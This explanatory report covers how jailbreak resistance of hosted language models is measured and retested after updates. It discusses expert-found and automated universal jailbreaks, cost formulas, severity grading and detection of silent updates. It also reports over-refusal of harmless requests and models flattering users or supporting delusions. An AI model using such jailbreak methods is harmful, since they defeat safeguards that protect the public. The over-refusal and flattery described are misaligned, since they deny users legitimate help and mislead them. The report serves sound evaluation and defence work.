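In the institute's newer tests of GPT-5.5, experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including tasks for agents, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Six hours is close to the seven in the earlier comparison, but the topics differ, so we can't infer that progress has stalled.

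### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

Expert time is scarce, so for its AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI automated the search for bypasses and measured the cost of the search in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

Timm and colleagues tested these attacks on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals were technical requests with no stated intent, and half were plainly malicious. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight goals per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more goals and then on the full 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak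 if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in any one domain.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost of each, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $58 is the amount spent on testing Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies total spending of about $3,700. It covers the fees for using the model but not the labour of building the toolkit, so an attacker without the toolkit would have to spend more. An attacker with the expert's skill could spend less, since 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok.

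According to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. The technical report contradicts this, because the attacks counted there needed to work in only one domain, and none was universal for biological requests.

Dividing the bill by the number of jailbreaks has another weakness, because an attacker may need only one. If all 63 were small changes to the same idea, they would also be harder to stumble on than 63 unrelated ones. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend before confirming a first universal jailbreak:

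$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\right] \times \frac{N}{W} \times R$$

Here $c$ is the price of one attempt. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests. The share $s$ that pass are tried on 95 more, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. $N$ is the number of candidates, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both checks. $R$ is 1 if the successful candidates are all different and rises as they become more alike.

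In an invented example, each attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of candidates pass the first check, 30 of 1,000 pass both, and $R = 1.5$. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts on each of 50 candidates and spends about $88.

By this measure, bypassing Grok cost between $102 and $206 in the four domains where it broke, and bypassing Gemini cost between $307 and $581. Both measures rank the models in the same order, but they rank Grok's domains differently. Cyber was its cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the second measure. The ranking of these models is therefore more reliable than a claim about which domain is a model's weakest.

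FAR.AI ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A single figure for each version would have hidden either the improvement in biology or the lack of improvement in the other domains.

### What "none found" means

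When no attack succeeds, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with 3, using the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such candidates would. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need to try at least 333 on average, which gives the bound of about $14,200. This is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less.

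The bound is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for biological requests to Grok 4.5. It depends on how much FAR.AI searched, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol or, for biological requests, than Grok. If FAR.AI had run twice as many random attacks and still found nothing, the bound would double, but the service would be no safer.

The bound also covers only attacks like the toolkit's, which don't adapt to the model's responses. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. On GPT-5.5, for example, neither the random nor the expert-chosen combinations produced a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute's experts had already found one for cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of the difference.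 In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, but FAR.AI left it out because it was too expensive to run at this scale.

Judge errors could also have hidden some universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's judge missed a third of the successful attacks on biological requests in the human-labelled sample. If it missed the same share for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and fail to reach the 75% threshold. The effect must be smaller than that, since the judge probably misses fewer of the most detailed answers and ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass. But these errors are still a reason to relabel by hand any attack that scores between about 50% and 75%, especially in biology.

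### Refusals by the model and blocks by the service

A service that blocks everything would be very hard to jailbreak. To avoid rewarding such a service, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index also scores answers to harmless requests. The index uses four public evaluations and one that Artificial Analysis wrote, which applies common jailbreak techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids arguments about whether a model should have refused.

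Two very different versions can get the same score. Suppose the index is a weighted average that counts refusals of harmful requests twice as much as answers to harmless requests. An old version that refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones scores 85. A new version that refuses 95% and answers only 65% also scores 85, although it turns away more than a third of legitimate users' requests.

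Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the service. FAR.AI's tests show how much this distinction can matter. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests to each service ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked it before the model produced anything. Each cell below gives that share, averaged over the technical and the plainly malicious requests, followed by the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak.

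| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% / $102 | 1% / $307 | 1% / none found | 100% / none found |
| Biological | 82% / none found | 99% / none found | 90% / none found | 100% / none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% / $136 | 0% / $393 | 11% / none found | 100% / none found |
| Explosives | 0% / $164 | 0% / $316 | 8% / none found | 100% / none found |
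| Cyber | 0% / $206 | 0% / $581 | 88% / none found | 100% / none found |

All four services blocked most of the biological requests, and none had a universal jailbreak in that domain. Gemini blocked almost nothing in the other domains, and its safeguards failed in all of them. This suggests that filters prevented many of the bypasses in biology, though the judge's errors there may have contributed to the result. But a filter that blocks many plain requests may still miss disguised ones. Grok blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was the domain where bypassing its safeguards took the least effort. Sol resisted attacks on chemistry and explosives with very few blocks of this kind, so its trained refusals or its output filters must have stopped them.

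*RefusalBench*, a May 2026 test of 19 models on biological research prompts, found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical requests. The odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere, with a 95% interval of 6 to 78 on the more cautious calculation. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, which suggests they came from a filter in the service rather than from the model's weights.

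The difference between what a service blocks and what its model refuses matters when a developer offers the same model without the filters. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests, its classifier blocks 90, and the model refuses 6 of the remaining 10. The service has stopped 96%. Without the classifier, the model might refuse anywhere from 6% to 96% of them, because nobody has seen how it responds to the 90 that the classifier blocked.

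Fable 5 is the extreme case because its service blocked every plain request in FAR.AI's test, so the results don't show how the model itself would have answered. An organisation that gets Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, can't rely on Fable 5's place on the leaderboard. It needs a separate test of the model with the safeguards it will use.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

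Even if jailbreaks rarely succeed or take a lot of effort to find, a developer still has to decide what to do about one that someone has found. In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release because of a cyber jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July. Governments and developers need to agree on how serious a jailbreak is, since a single one can lead to a product being withdrawn.

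Anthropic then published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: how many different attacks does it help with?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models does it take to use?
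- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain it?

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the total of the four scores sets a provisional level. Graders can raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

The rule about capability gain keeps harmless answers from being counted as bypasses. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block some harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. If a trick gets one of those harmless requests answered, a simple success rate based only on refusals would count it as a bypass, even though it gives an attacker no new capability.

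A jailbreak's severity can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw first would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would get level 0. Severity may also rise when a developer replaces a model with a more capable one, because an old jailbreak that still works may give a larger capability gain, even if the new model refuses just as often. A developer should therefore grade surviving jailbreaks again on each new version.

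The grades depend on judgement, and a company that grades jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores. Forbidding graders to lower the provisional level helps only if they scored the four questions fairly. If outside experts scored the same jailbreaks independently, measuring their agreement in the same way as for human labels would show how far two grades can be compared.

### Choosing a measure

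These methods measure different things, and the ones that take the most work aren't always the most informative. When two models are both weakly defended, an ordinary success rate can show a difference between them that would take experts many hours to confirm.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt, as in Gray Swan's tracker | Modest differences between services that often fail | Differences between services that stop nearly every attack in the test | Model fees, once someone has written the attacks |
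| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Weaknesses that take adaptation or a new idea to exploit | Small differences, unless many experts take part | Hours or days of specialists' time per version and topic |
| Dollars per universal jailbreak | Large differences in resistance to combinations of known techniques | Adaptive attacks, and any ranking of services where the search finds nothing | Thousands of dollars in fees per model, plus the toolkit |
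| Refusals combined with harmless answers | Safety gained by refusing too much | How long a determined attacker would need | Model fees and two sets of requests |
| Severity grade | Whether a known jailbreak gives attackers anything new | Jailbreaks that nobody has reported | Expert judgement on each jailbreak, repeated as models and tools change |

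## Deciding what to retest after an update

A jailbreak test measures a model as it is on the day of the test. When the developer releases an update, the tester has to decide which old results still hold and which tests to run again. With a hosted model, the tester may first have to find out whether anything has changed.

### How a hosted model can change under the same name

Customers choose a hosted model by sending its name to the provider. Some names, such as "gpt-5", are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer model at any time. Others, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", are dated snapshots, which should stay fixed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" changed across ten documented releases in 19 months.

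All nine model providers in the study offer versioned names, but only two publish which snapshots their aliases currently point to. A provider can also change the service without changing a snapshot's weights, by altering the system prompt, filters or routing. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reach is the one in the published safety tests. Replicate, a hosting company, comes closest by labeling each deployment with a hash (a code computed from the contents), so a tester can check later that the files are identical.

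In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked for unannounced changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 hosted endpoints every hour for over four months. They recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply and looked for shifts well beyond the usual fluctuations. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months, but no provider confirmed any of them. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

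This method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it works only where the provider returns token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem using only a model's replies. Neither approach can distinguish weaker refusals from new hardware, so an alarm is a reason to retest but doesn't by itself show that safety has changed.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI offers for studying ChatGPT. In August 2025, bad behaviour (such as flattery and support for delusions) outweighed good behaviour (such as pushing back) by about ten to one. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, which covered only 14 conversations. But GPT-4o's results barely changed between the same two tests, so a difference in method is unlikely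 to explain the whole reversal.

Google replaced the Gemini 2.5 Pro model behind its endpoint twice in 2025 while one team was developing a test of harmful persuasion. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports that the newest version tried to persuade people about 50 percentage points less often on topics such as committing physical violence. Google announced these releases, but a test result from March would still have been badly wrong by August.

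The evidence in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but random variation between responses could also explain a single failure.

### The 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For one task, a small jailbreak test, they collected 100 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, sent each one both plain and inside a popular role-play jailbreak, and labelled the responses by hand. The table shows the share of questions that each snapshot answered directly.

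| Model | Plain, March | Plain, June | Jailbreak, March | Jailbreak, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's fall from 78% to 31% is much too large to be chance. GPT-3.5's improvement under attack could easily be chance, because its result changed on only four questions, which gives an exact p-value of 0.125.

The test used a single attack, the most popular on a public jailbreak site. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 to refuse that prompt without making it harder to jailbreak in other ways. The researchers also counted direct answers without checking whether they were useful.

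Critics concentrated on the study's other tasks. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the first version, argues that the study showed changes in behaviour but no loss of ability. Every number in the study's test of recognising primes was prime, and GPT-4 seemed to get much worse at it. When the critics tried composite numbers, they found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite".

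Chen and colleagues later made half the numbers composite and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The disagreement may be due to the critics having removed composites with small factors, while the revised study kept even numbers and other easy cases.

The study also scored computer code on whether it ran without editing. GPT-4's score fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June snapshot added formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the June snapshot scored 70% and the March snapshot still scored 52%. A jailbreak judge can similarly mis-score a new version that writes in a different style.

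### A full retest and a short one

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of important tests and rerunning it whenever the provider or model version changes. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set each time. For jailbreaks, a full retest has seven steps:

1. Set the margins for an acceptable change.
2. Record the snapshot, date, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and any known filters. If the old version is still available, test it on the same day as the new one.
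3. Run part of the test twice on the old version to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Replay attacks that once worked, and report each well-known public jailbreak separately.
5. Search for new attacks on both versions, with the same budget as before.
6. Send harmless look-alikes to both versions, some of them inside jailbreaks.
7. Have people label a sample of each version's responses, and estimate the judge's error rates again. Then compare the corrected results with the margins.

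The provider may withdraw the old version before the tester needs it again, so the tester should save all of the old version's responses. Another host may still offer the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September. But hosts can use different filters or compression, so a copy elsewhere may behave differently. Testers also need to check their contracts, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that ban or could discourage benchmarking.

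Models with a reasoning switch need testing in both settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model whose training data was three-quarters harmful answered the test questions much like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, answers got steadily worse as the harmful share of the training data grew, so testing only with reasoning on would have missed most of the damage.

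Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge scores a model before and after a change. They cancel out only if the judge makes the same errors on both versions, and evaluators can check this with the new human labels in step 7.

*RADE* suggests a simple measure of how much an update changed:

$$D = \Pr\left[\,g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\,\right]$$

Here $g$ is the type of outcome for request $x$, such as an answer or a refusal. In the earlier example of 300 requests, 35 broke only one of the two versions, so $D$ is 11.7%, although the success rate fell by only five points. A high $D$ doesn't mean the update is worse, but someone should read the requests whose outcomes changed. The tester should also compare $D$ with its value for two runs of the same version. In the 2023 study, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between March and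 June, while repeat runs of a single snapshot differed by 2.8% and 7.0%.

A short retest includes the plain harmful requests, the replayed attacks, the harmless look-alikes and a few new requests, but no search for new attacks. If the results change by more than they vary between repeat runs, or if a public jailbreak starts working, the tester should run the full procedure.

| Change | Retest | Reason |
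|---|---|---|
| New base model | Full | Different jailbreaks may work, even with the same safety training |
| New kind of input, such as images | Full | The old attacks don't cover the new route |
| New post-training or fine-tuning | Full | It can weaken refusals by accident |
| New tools or access to private data | Full | A successful attack can do more damage |
| New compression | Short | Large losses will show up, and small ones are hard to predict |
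| New system prompt, filter setting or routing | Short | The weights are the same, but the service may block different requests |
| Unexplained alarm from a change detector | Short | The cause may be harmless |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise recommends treating updates as security events, especially when a model can use tools or private data. Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators require a full re-evaluation after a large change in abilities or refusals, but only disclosure after a change to a filter or system prompt. Disclosure alone seems too little for a service that relies on its filters to stop most attacks. If a provider removes one, a full retest is sensible even though the model is the same.

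### A worked decision

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant on a hosted model, and the developer releases a successor with new post-training. Before testing the successor, the bank decides to accept a rise of up to two percentage points in the success rate of a new attack search, and up to three in the refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The figures in this example are invented. The tester replays 400 attacks that worked in earlier tests, then runs five new searches for attacks on each version, using the same 200 harmful requests and up to 50 attempts per request. Last, the tester sends both versions 400 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

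| Test | Old version | New version | Change in points | 90% interval | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that succeed | 90% | 8% | −82 | Not needed | None |
| Requests broken by a new search | 14% | 21% | +7 | +4.1 to +9.9 | +2 |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 6% | 12% | +6 | +3.4 to +8.6 | +3 |

Five searches on the old version each broke 11–17% of requests, and five on the new version each broke 18–25%. The two ranges don't overlap, which gives a p-value of 0.008. People confirmed 91 of 100 apparent successes on the old version and 88 of 100 on the new one, and the judge missed few successes on either. Judge errors explain only about one point of the seven-point difference between versions.

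The new version fails on both limits. The developer may have trained it to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, though the tester can't confirm this from outside. Such training would block the replayed attacks and some harmless requests but leave the model open to new attacks.

The bank should keep the old version for now, if its snapshot is still available. But if the replayed attacks include public jailbreaks, anyone could easily copy them to attack the old version. The bank could add a filter that blocks those attacks, then briefly retest the old version with the filter on. The filter is less urgent if all the attacks came from the bank's own private searches.

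The table shows what the tester can fairly report.

| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| Of the attacks that used to work, 8% still do | The new version is 91% harder to jailbreak |
| New searches broke 21% of test requests, up from 14% | In ordinary use, 21% of harmful requests succeed |
| The new version refuses 12% of harmless look-alikes, up from 6% | It refuses twice as many of customers' ordinary questions |
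| The new version failed both limits | The developer's safety training got worse |

The last claim in the right-hand column might be true, but a change in the base model or the provider's filters could produce the same results. In an average of the three tests, the large improvement on old attacks would hide both failures.

### When an earlier result can stand

Retesting everything would be wasteful, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets companies reuse some earlier work. The code is a voluntary way to meet obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the chapter.

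Under the code, a company must carry out a full risk assessment before it releases a model, and again before it releases a deliberate change that materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Such changes could include further post-training, new tools and more computing power for each response. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an old assessment that still apply.

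A company can also argue that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or been on the market before the code was published. The company also needs enough information about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and the code assumes a company has this information about its own models.

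A model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk doesn't need a report update every six months. "Similarly safe or safer" models also don't need a published summary of their reports. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, companies can use the same argument to avoid an independent external evaluation, and the decision depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The company still has to justify the claim in its report to the EU's AI Office.

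*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains the clause using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If a company trains all three together, shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it may not need to start again with Sonnet.

As with the two gpt-oss models, this reasoning is safer for dangerous abilities than for resistance to jailbreaks, so a tester who accepts an earlier result about a model's abilities should still at least briefly retest its refusals. A reference model that qualifies only because of its release date may also never have had a full assessment under the code.

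AI companies' safety frameworks also call for repeated testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview that includes the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that companies typically plan evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. These policies concern severe risks, so a bank worried about fraud can't assume that a developer who followed its framework also retested the updated model on fraud requests.

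### Better than the last version, but good enough?

Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers publish safety comparisons between a new model and its predecessor. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gives changes in refusal rates and safety scores relative to Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can't determine from a change alone how often the new model fails.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 compares the model with earlier Opus models and says that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate what the model could do, but it doesn't describe the released model exactly. It would also make a comparison with an older model unfair if Anthropic had chosen the older model's highest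 score from fewer snapshots.

A model that improves on a poor predecessor can still be unsafe. When Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT through its ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per turn.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is still useful, partly because customers often have to choose between the two. Developers also tend to test with unusually difficult requests, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, so a 10% failure rate is a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. A fall from 20% to 10% on the same requests is easier to interpret.

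Small declines between versions can add up to an unacceptable one, even if each is acceptable on its own. If a model starts with an attack success rate of 5% and each of five updates raises it by 1.9 points, every update stays within a two-point margin, but the final rate is 14.5%. Testers can prevent this by also setting a fixed upper limit on the rate and comparing each new version with the first one as well as the previous one.

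A fixed limit can also be a cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the price of a reliable jailbreak, and a customer could require every new version to cost at least a set amount to jailbreak reliably, whatever the previous version scored.
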